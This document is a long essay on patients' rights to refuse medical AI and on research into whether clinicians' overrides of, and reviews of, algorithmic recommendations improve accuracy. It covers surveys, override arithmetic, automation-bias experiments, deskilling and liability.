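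*The ménage à trois of healthcare* proposes letting patients accept or reject AI at each step of their care, after someone has explained the consequences of each choice. Ruth could let software read her tissue slides but ask her oncologist to decide about chemotherapy without it. This could reduce the cost of providing alternatives, because the hospital would need one only for the step she objects to. But the proposal also calls for trained staff to guide patients through consent, and a patient with a complicated illness might face many of these choices.

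### A general right to a human decision

Some lawyers have asked whether people should have a right to a human decision in any important matter. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who examined the possible justifications for such a right and found each inadequate. Huq would prefer a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He was writing about governments' use of algorithms in matters such as welfare and bail, and he proposed letting people go to court to enforce a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision.

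A prediction is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it implies. If the software gives many women a 20% chance of recurrence, about 20 in every 100 of them should have a recurrence.

Huq's argument is clearly strong in medicine. If an oncologist is wrong more often than the software, a patient who insists on the oncologist's unaided opinion is less likely to get the right treatment. But calibration concerns only predictions, and a better decision for Marta also depends on somebody finding out how much she minds nerve damage. Huq could answer that software might eventually find this out too, and if it did so better than a busy oncologist, Marta's values would no longer be a reason to insist on a person.

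In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the broader argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines will improve on them. They argue that it overlooks the complexity of both human and machine decisions, and that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. In a cancer clinic, this might mean noticing that a patient agrees to everything because she is frightened. An oncologist may miss this too, so a right to a human decision wouldn't guarantee that anyone notices.

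Kaminski and Urban (2021) take a position between Huq's and a right to refuse. In *The Right to Contest AI*, they argue that individuals should be able to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems themselves. A hospital could then use the software first, as long as the patient could challenge the result. A right to contest would help a woman whose record contains the wrong tumour size, but not one who objects to AI even when it is right.

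Shany (2023) identifies three criteria from past justifications of new human rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The analysis seems the hardest to supply for a right to refuse AI in medicine. If appointments are too short, or the software has the wrong threshold, removing the software may leave the patient no better off. Advocates would have to show that some harm remains after the hospital fixes these problems.

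### The 2025 call for patient rights

In 2025, Ploug and Holm returned to the subject with Rikke Frank Jørgensen, Hanne Marie Motzfeldt and Naomi Ploug, in a commentary on the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act treats medical AI as high-risk and places strict controls on the companies that provide it and the organisations that use it. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, the commentary argues that this approach overlooks individual patients' preferences, the long-term and systemic effects of AI, and the disempowerment of patients in the regulatory process. It proposes that patients should have rights to:

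- request an explanation;
- give or withdraw consent;
- seek a second opinion;
- refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent.

The last of these would matter if, for example, software inferred from someone's social media posts that they were depressed. That person may not have gone to a doctor.

The argument about preferences is the strongest. A regulator can establish that a system is accurate enough for hospitals to use, but not that its treatment threshold suits Marta. Individual rights seem less useful against systemic effects. If AI slowly erodes doctors' skills, a few patients withdrawing consent won't restore them. And if the problem is that patients have no influence over regulation, letting them help write the rules would address it more directly than asking for their consent in the clinic.

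A right to withdraw consent also doesn't specify what happens next. Holm (2024) was more explicit in slides for a talk in Basel, listing a right to refuse AI involvement and receive "human only" care. This right requires more of the hospital, which has to provide that care.

Other writers share the complaint about the AI Act. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* observes that the Act emphasises obligations more than new rights, and that it lets patients complain about infringements but gives them almost no part in preventing harm. *From Bench to Bedside* cites Ebers's criticism that the Act creates no duties to the people an AI system affects.

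*Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (2025) would adapt traditional patients' rights, such as privacy and informed consent, to AI. Its proposed charter includes a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making and a right to meaningful human contact, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. European data protection law already has a general rule about solely automated decisions, but van Kolfschooten thinks a specific right for patients is missing. Such a right would be narrower than the one Ploug and Holm defended in 2020, because an oncologist who really made the decision could still use the software.

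### What patients say they want

The 15 American focus groups met between November 2019 and February 2020 and included 87 people. Participants were generally enthusiastic about AI, but *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that they wanted the chance to opt out, and wanted doctors to catch its mistakes and remain responsible for treatment. None reported experience of AI in their own care, 93% were white, and nearly half had worked in health care or health science, so their expectations may not be typical of patients.

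Smith and Ives (2025) surveyed 42 people in Britain, including patients and health professionals, for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*. One respondent with a chronic illness didn't want a computer to make decisions, because it could never take account of personal circumstances and values. A health professional said that most patients preferred to leave decisions to the professional, as long as they got clear explanations and could ask questions. Another respondent pointed out that most patients wouldn't know a hospital had used AI on them. It is hard to tell how many would refuse if they knew.

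Larger surveys make people choose between things they want. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, invited 1,678 Danish adults, of whom 1,027 completed the survey. Each respondent made 12 choices, each time picking one of three imaginary AI systems or none. The systems varied in six features, so the researchers could work out how much each one influenced the choices.

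Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, and the quality of the explanation for 27.3%. Whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination accounted for 14.8%, and performance for only 6.6%. Danes may still care about accuracy, because every system on offer was at least as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues accept that including worse systems would probably have changed the result.

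*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports an American survey in which 3,000 adults imagined that they had a rash and that AI would diagnose it from a photograph. Respondents saw visits in pairs and chose one from each pair. They were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 32.5 points more likely if the AI was better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner.

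The two surveys disagree less about whether performance matters than they first seem to. In both, once the software was as good as an ordinary doctor, the human role counted for more than further accuracy. AI that merely matched a general practitioner already accounted for 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Improving it from that level to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, which is less than the clinician added. The comparison is rough, since a clinician who is present may not be responsible for the decision, and a rash is much less serious than cancer.

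The value of explanations is harder to judge, because people's answers depend on the question. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey in which patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. But when citizens' juries in Britain had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one for health care, between 86% and 92% of participants chose accuracy. If Ruth's hospital told her that it could explain her result only by using a less accurate model, she might well do without the explanation.

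The largest of these surveys, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), covered 13,806 patients from 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients generally supported AI in health care but preferred systems whose decisions could be explained and wanted doctors to lead decisions. The hospitals used convenience samples, so the findings may not hold for patients in general.

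A right to refuse would mainly protect people who disagree with the majority, so majority approval doesn't settle whether the right should exist. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes an earlier survey of 1,183 people with chronic illnesses, in which 50% saw AI and wearable monitoring devices as beneficial and 11% saw them as dangerous. The American survey can't show how many people would refuse, because every visit it offered involved AI. It also didn't include the choice a hospital might give a patient, such as waiting three more weeks for a doctor to work without AI.

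*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, reports experiments that suggest why people resist medical algorithms. Participants were more reluctant to use a computer than a human provider, even when told that both performed equally well. The researchers traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case. The reluctance faded when the researchers described the care as personalised, or when the computer only supported a doctor who made the decision.

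The same worry can turn people against doctors. Bracic and colleagues cite research by Frank and others, who found that patients were more likely to prefer an AI diagnosis if they thought clinicians would ignore their unique characteristics. If her oncologist never asked what she does for a living, Marta might prefer to rely on the software.

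## When clinicians override an algorithm, how often are they right?

A patient who asks her oncologist to set aside the software's recommendation is trusting the oncologist to do better than the software. That trust can be misplaced even when the oncologist is experienced and careful, because overriding a good algorithm only helps if the clinician can tell when it is wrong. Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before hospitals used AI, and the experts mostly did no better than the formulas.

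### Meehl and the broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the facts about a person, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the facts in the same way for everyone. Meehl found 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the statistical method was at least as accurate as the experts.

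Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but we know that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula, but this one would keep him at home. An oncologist who knows that a patient's heart is too weak for chemotherapy has the same kind of reason to overrule software that doesn't account for heart disease.

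The best-known later count is a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than the experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, statistical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

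Doctors making diagnoses have done better against simple formulas. Many use clinical prediction rules, short scoring systems that add up symptoms and test results. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from a limited set of studies that these rules were rarely superior to a doctor's judgement. No rule beat the doctors at both catching the disease and ruling it out. But a rule with half a dozen items leaves out much of what a doctor notices, more than a model that analyzes the whole scan does.

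### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose every case has two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, and one of them is right. A clinician overrides the algorithm in n cases, and a share q of those overrides is right. Whenever the override is right, the algorithm was wrong, and the reverse. So before the clinician stepped in, (1 − q) × n of these cases had the right answer, and afterwards q × n do. The number of correct decisions changes by

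q × n − (1 − q) × n = n(2q − 1)

This is positive only if q is above one half.

Suppose an algorithm is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a clinician overrides it in 100 of the 1,000. If 60 of the overrides are right, the clinician corrects 60 errors and introduces 40, so the number of correct decisions rises to 870. If only 40 are right, it falls to 830.

The algorithm is wrong in 15% of all cases, so a clinician who overrode 100 cases at random would be right in about 15 of them. The clinician whose overrides are right 40% of the time finds errors at well over twice that rate, but still leaves patients worse off overall. This clinician may also believe that the overrides are helping, because the 40 patients in every 100 overrides whom the algorithm would have got wrong are easy to remember.

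In *Science* in 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl similarly concluded from the research that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more predictions than they correct.

When there are more than two possible diagnoses, the clinician and the algorithm can both be wrong, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't change the number of correct ones. Overrides raise accuracy if more of them correct a wrong diagnosis than replace a right one, which can happen even when fewer than half of them are right.

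### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. Let G be the good that a right override does and L the harm that a wrong one does. Overriding is worthwhile when q × G > (1 − q) × L, which means when

q > L ÷ (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the result is again one half. But suppose missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Then a doctor who orders a biopsy when the algorithm has called a lump benign needs to be right only 20% of the time, while one who cancels a biopsy the algorithm recommended needs to be right 80% of the time.

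The clinician who was right in 40 of 100 overrides could therefore be doing a lot of good or a lot of harm. If the clinician ordered a biopsy in all 100 cases, patients would gain even though accuracy had fallen, because the 40 cancers found, at four points each, would count for 160 and the 60 needless biopsies for 60. If the clinician cancelled a biopsy in all 100, patients would lose, because the 60 missed cancers would count for 240 and the 40 needless biopsies avoided for 40.

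The break-even point can be high for a preventive treatment such as chemotherapy. Of 100 women like Ruth and Marta, chemotherapy would spare only 6 a recurrence, so an oncologist who overrode the software and withheld it from all 100 would be right, in hindsight, about 94. Women who share Ruth's priorities consider the side effects 3% as bad as a recurrence. A right override spares them that 3%, while a wrong one does a net harm of 97%, because it leads to a recurrence but still avoids the side effects. Overrides would therefore have to be right more than 97% of the time to benefit these women overall. Marta minds the side effects more, which lowers her break-even point to 90%, so overrides that are right 94% of the time would benefit women like her overall.

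The oncologist would never learn which women were the 94, because if a woman goes without chemotherapy and her cancer returns, nobody can tell whether the drugs would have prevented it. This is one reason much of the research on overrides concerns diagnosis, and why studies of treatment usually compare the doctor's plan with a guideline.

### Clinicians, algorithms and both together

To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to compare how clinicians do alone, how the algorithm does alone, and how clinicians do with the algorithm, all on the same cases. Many studies emphasise how clinicians do with and without the algorithm. That comparison can show that the algorithm helps clinicians, but not that clinicians improve on the algorithm.

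A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate. The experiments were published between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so most of the AI systems in them are now obsolete. As AI has improved, it has probably become more accurate than people in more cases.

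A trial with GPT-4 from the same period gave a similar result. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) had 50 American doctors diagnose written cases, some with access to the model and some without. Access did not significantly change the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

More recent experiments usually find that AI does help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They could then change their answers after seeing those from CORA, a language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, and one got worse.

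That is a clear gain over doctors working alone. But the counts in the paper show that CORA by itself was right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5%, on the same questions. The physicians with CORA were right 608 times, so they would have got 36 more answers right by copying it every time.

In 219 cases, either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both. The physicians declined to follow CORA in 92 of these, and they were right in 31, or 34%. Chanda and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their counts. CORA was wrong in only 22% of the 219 cases, so the physicians were better than chance at choosing when to reject its answer. Even so, they gave 30 fewer correct answers than if they had always followed CORA in these cases. They lost six more by abandoning a right answer that CORA had also given.

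The physicians also judged whether the sources CORA cited supported its answer. Overriding CORA was right in 23 of 56 cases (41%) when they thought none of the sources did, and in 8 of 36 (22%) when they thought at least one did. Checking the sources seems to have been useful for deciding when to override, though even in the first group fewer than half of the overrides were right.

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from treating patients, and the AI may have seen some of these questions in training, since they came from public benchmarks. But the version of CORA that the physicians checked was fairly weak, because it ran on a small open model, Llama-4 Scout. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of benchmark questions correctly, which would leave a physician fewer errors to find.

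*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also shows physicians' reluctance to give up their own answers. With the AI's help, physicians corrected 35.4% to 47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses, depending on the physician. The AI may have made some of the remaining errors too, so they weren't necessarily all refusals of good advice. Physicians also sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion, but every senior physician gained more correct diagnoses than they lost.

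As an algorithm becomes more accurate, clinicians have fewer errors to correct by overriding it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which eight pathologists each made diagnoses with and without AI. The model alone was right in 97.7% of cases, so it would make 23 errors in 1,000 such cases. A pathologist who overrode it 100 times could correct at most those 23 errors and would replace at least 77 right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy would fall. In the trial, pathologists went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer in only 32 readings, or 0.6% of those with AI.

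### Treatment plans

Studies of treatment also find that AI helps, but mistakes are harder to define. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 invented patients, with one physician per patient. After submitting a plan, the physician saw an AI recommendation and could revise the plan. The share of plans that followed the guidance in a medical reference work rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The revisions moved 51 plans into a better category and 6 into a worse one.

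Adherence rose most on specialist cases, where it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Physicians were also least likely to leave their plans unchanged on those cases, whereas they left them unchanged on 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases. This is roughly what one would hope for, since a family doctor has less reason to resist good advice about an unfamiliar specialty.

Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. Physicians write short notes and put off tests that are unlikely to matter, but a language model can easily list every test. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring penalises omissions more than excess, and they cite other research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the treating physicians did. A doctor who leaves out a test because the patient is frail and dreads hospitals might therefore lose marks for a sensible override. One physician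 in the study did reject a plainly unsound recommendation to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test.

The study had no control group that revised without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which every physician diagnosed the cases alone and then reassessed them using internet resources, with or without the AI. Both groups had a second look, so the comparison isolates what the AI added.

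*First, do NOHARM* (2025) was larger than the Google study, with 101 fully qualified American generalists who each worked on six specialist consultation cases. Each physician worked under three conditions in random order. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, AI assistance also improved these physicians' plans, as it did in randomised studies of general medicine and cardiology.

Better treatment plans don't necessarily make patients healthier. Bergamaschi and colleagues also describe a 2026 trial by Agweyu and others that tested an AI system in real primary care, randomising groups rather than individual patients. The system improved documentation and treatment plans but did not produce a statistically significant reduction in treatment failure after 14 days. That outcome is closer to what patients care about than a score on a written case. However, many complaints seen in primary care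 get better within two weeks whatever the treatment plan, so a real benefit could have been hard to detect.

### What the clinician knows and the model does not

In the studies by Chanda's and Bergamaschi's teams, the physician and the AI worked from the same written case. The physician had no patient to examine or talk to, and so couldn't notice a limp or learn that a patient had stopped taking her tablets. A physician who disagreed with the AI was interpreting the same facts differently, and statistical methods have done well at interpreting shared facts since Meehl's first count. These studies are therefore strong evidence against overriding an accurate algorithm on a hunch, but they provide very little evidence about overriding it because the physician knows something the algorithm wasn't given.

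Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the "broken leg" case, in which a clinician knows something the algorithm doesn't. They asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

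Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

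The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make with a risk score. What a clinician knows can improve the estimate only if the model hasn't already used it. Suppose the software's 20% already accounts for the high grade of Ruth's tumour. If her oncologist sees the high grade in the pathology report and raises the estimate to 30% because of it, the oncologist has counted the grade twice.

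*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses 227 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patient cases, again with and without AI and clinical history. It scores each radiologist against the average opinion of five experts. That standard is reasonable when no biopsy can settle the question, but a radiologist who noticed something all five experts had missed would get a lower accuracy score, so some correct overrides may be counted as wrong.

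Clinicians often know something the algorithm doesn't. An oncologist might see that a patient gets breathless crossing the room, or know that the tumour size in the record is wrong. But extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse against formulas when the data included an interview with the patient, perhaps because a vivid conversation can distract from duller facts that predict more. A good reason to override is a definite fact that the model lacks and that clearly matters to the outcome. "The scan of her heart last week was abnormal" would qualify, but "she seems stronger than most women her age" probably wouldn't.

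### Why override rates do not show who was right

Hospitals can count overrides much more easily than they can check whether the overrides were right. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These alerts appear when a doctor prescribes, for example, two drugs that interact.

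An override rate of 90% could mean that doctors are ignoring serious dangers, or that most of the alerts are pointless. Suppose two hospitals each override 90 of 100 alerts. At the first, 85 of the overrides are right, because the alerts concern drug interactions that the doctors already know about and are monitoring. At the second, only 40 are right. The first hospital needs better software, and the second needs to find out why its doctors aren't acting on good warnings.

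The share of overrides that are right can be misleading if some mistakes are much worse than others. In the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model, there were 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right 96% of the time but would have missed every case of sepsis that the model caught.

Someone has to review the records to find out whether an override was right, and even then the answer may be uncertain. If a doctor overrides a warning and the patient comes to no harm, the doctor may have been right, or the patient may have been lucky. Override rates also don't show whether the recommendations that clinicians accepted were correct. A low rate might mean that the software is excellent, or it might reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

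### Learning from overrides

Singh and colleagues think hospitals should treat overrides as information about the software and the people using it. They propose training the software on overrides, much as developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. An override is also a choice between two actions, and when the illness is chronic, the hospital can see what happens to the patient over the following months.

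The difficulty is that clinicians override for different reasons. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

- context: the clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't;
- judgement: both have the same information, and the clinician disagrees;
- workflow: the clinician agrees but has no time or staff to act today;
- protocol: a rule of the clinic takes precedence;
- capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

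In their example, the software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization, for a patient with heart failure. An experienced doctor who rejects it because the patient's potassium is too high has given a medical reason. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist has shown only that he needs support. A third clinician accepts 95% of the software's recommendations, so accepting this one shows almost nothing.

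Software that took all three responses at face value could learn the wrong lesson. If 35 of 50 doctors avoided the drug because they were unsure how to use it, the system might conclude that the drug was a poor choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". To prevent it, they give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the task in question. In simplified form, the chance that a clinician prefers an alternative a to the recommendation r is

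σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)])

Here R is the true value of each action, and β increases with the clinician's skill. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Suppose a is better than r by one unit. A skilled clinician with a β of 3 would choose it about 95% of the time, so their choice is good evidence of which action is better. A novice with a β of 0.2 would choose it about 55% of the time, so their choice is hardly more informative than a coin toss.

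This framework has no published results yet. Its weakest point is probably that clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer from patterns whether a doctor lacked skill or had a good reason. If it mistakes a good reason for inexperience, it will discount the overrides it most needs to learn from. Singh and colleagues also let the value of an action depend on how the clinic is paid, because a doctor paid per visit may refer a patient for financial reasons and the system should recognise that. But the software could then learn to recommend what suits the clinic's contract, which the patient may know nothing about.

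None of the five categories covers a patient's refusal. If Marta turned down chemotherapy and her oncologist recorded an override, the nearest fit would be context, because she had told the oncologist something that wasn't in her record. The software could then learn that nerve damage is a particular concern for watchmakers. If it filed her refusal under judgement instead, it might learn that chemotherapy was a poor recommendation at a 20% risk, and stop recommending it to Ruth.

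## Does human review catch the algorithm's mistakes?

To find out how often clinicians accept a wrong recommendation, researchers plant mistakes in the advice and see what the clinicians do with them.

### How a review goes wrong

Suppose Ruth asks a second oncologist to review her case while her record still gives her tumour size as 32 millimetres instead of 23. The reviewer first sees a 20% risk and a recommendation of chemotherapy. People's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so the reviewer may begin by looking for reasons why 20% is about right. The correct measurement is in the pathology report, which may be on another hospital's system. With eight minutes for the case, the reviewer may never look at the report.

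A reviewer who feels uneasy about the 20% figure may be out of practice at estimating such risks without software, and so have only a vague suspicion to weigh against a precise number. Disagreeing is also risky for the reviewer. If Ruth skips chemotherapy on the reviewer's advice and her cancer returns, her lawyer will ask why the reviewer ignored the recommendation.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

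In a well-known experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

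*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the drops include any benefit from the correct advice. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. A real product might mislead radiologists less often, or more often if its mistakes were so rare that nobody expected them.

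Some of this may be deference to advice in general. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. Ruth's reviewer could therefore anchor on her first oncologist's opinion as easily as on the software's recommendation.

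Doctors now choose to consult language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of them received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

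The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound recommendations, it was right only about 62% of the time on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

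No hospital would use a system that was wrong half the time. If one were wrong in 5% of cases, losing 29 points of accuracy on those cases would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 95% could easily make up for that. The hospital would then have a reason to keep the software, but the overall gain wouldn't help a patient in the 5%, who most needs the review to work.

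The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues used mistakes that the AI system, CORA, had made by itself. Of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, the physician's first answer was also wrong in 44. The physician's first answer was right in the other 48, but in 17 of those the physician switched to CORA's wrong answer.

Physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources CORA cited supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't control what the physicians thought of the sources, so some may have judged a source more favorably because CORA had already persuaded them. Still, a busy reviewer would take a citation that seems relevant as a sign that the answer is safe.

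Other studies are more encouraging. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 0.2%, though the model made so few mistakes that they had little chance to be misled. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial of AMIE, an experimental medical model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and cardiologists who used the model made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that cardiologists reported, so it leaves out any they missed.

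*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in a working clinic by comparing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

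### Experience, time and the step from finding to treatment

Experience only partly protected Dratsch's radiologists, but it seems to have fully protected the most experienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined brain scans, some with a false AI finding of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false findings as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, so the last result is weak evidence for trusting senior reviewers.

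Time pressure had a less obvious effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The important threshold was 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved their estimates to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times, and 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Those 38 were about 7% of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right. This rate was about the same when the experts were short of time, but their estimates were further from the true percentages. The researchers had too little data left to make more than a descriptive comparison.

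A reviewer can also read the evidence correctly and still follow wrong advice about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and chose how to manage each patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

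This may be the most worrying of these results for a patient facing chemotherapy. An oncologist could read Ruth's pathology report accurately and still let the software decide her treatment. A hospital that tested only whether its reviewers read reports correctly would miss the problem.

### Loss of practice

Reviewers who use an algorithm every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around anything suspicious on the video.

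Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced this kind of AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

This observational study of 1,443 patients compared different patients from different months. Nobody randomly assigned which endoscopists would get AI or which examinations they would do without it. If the later patients were healthier, or the endoscopists were busier, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. The study also can't show how long such a loss would last.

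Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers had removed it. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. The rates before AI and after its removal were not significantly different once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%.

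This trial can't rule out a modest loss either. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trial lasted long enough for them to improve simply by practising. The experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little.

The two studies also measured different things. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital considering dropping its software more than a patient who asks for one unaided review in a hospital where everyone uses the software all day, because her reviewer is in the same position as the Polish endoscopists.

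### Blame for disagreeing

Malpractice cases usually settle out of court or take years, so researchers use mock jurors to study how people assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient sues. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

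The radiologist missed the bleed each time. Agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist's case a little, and contradicting it hurt the case when the AI was right. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

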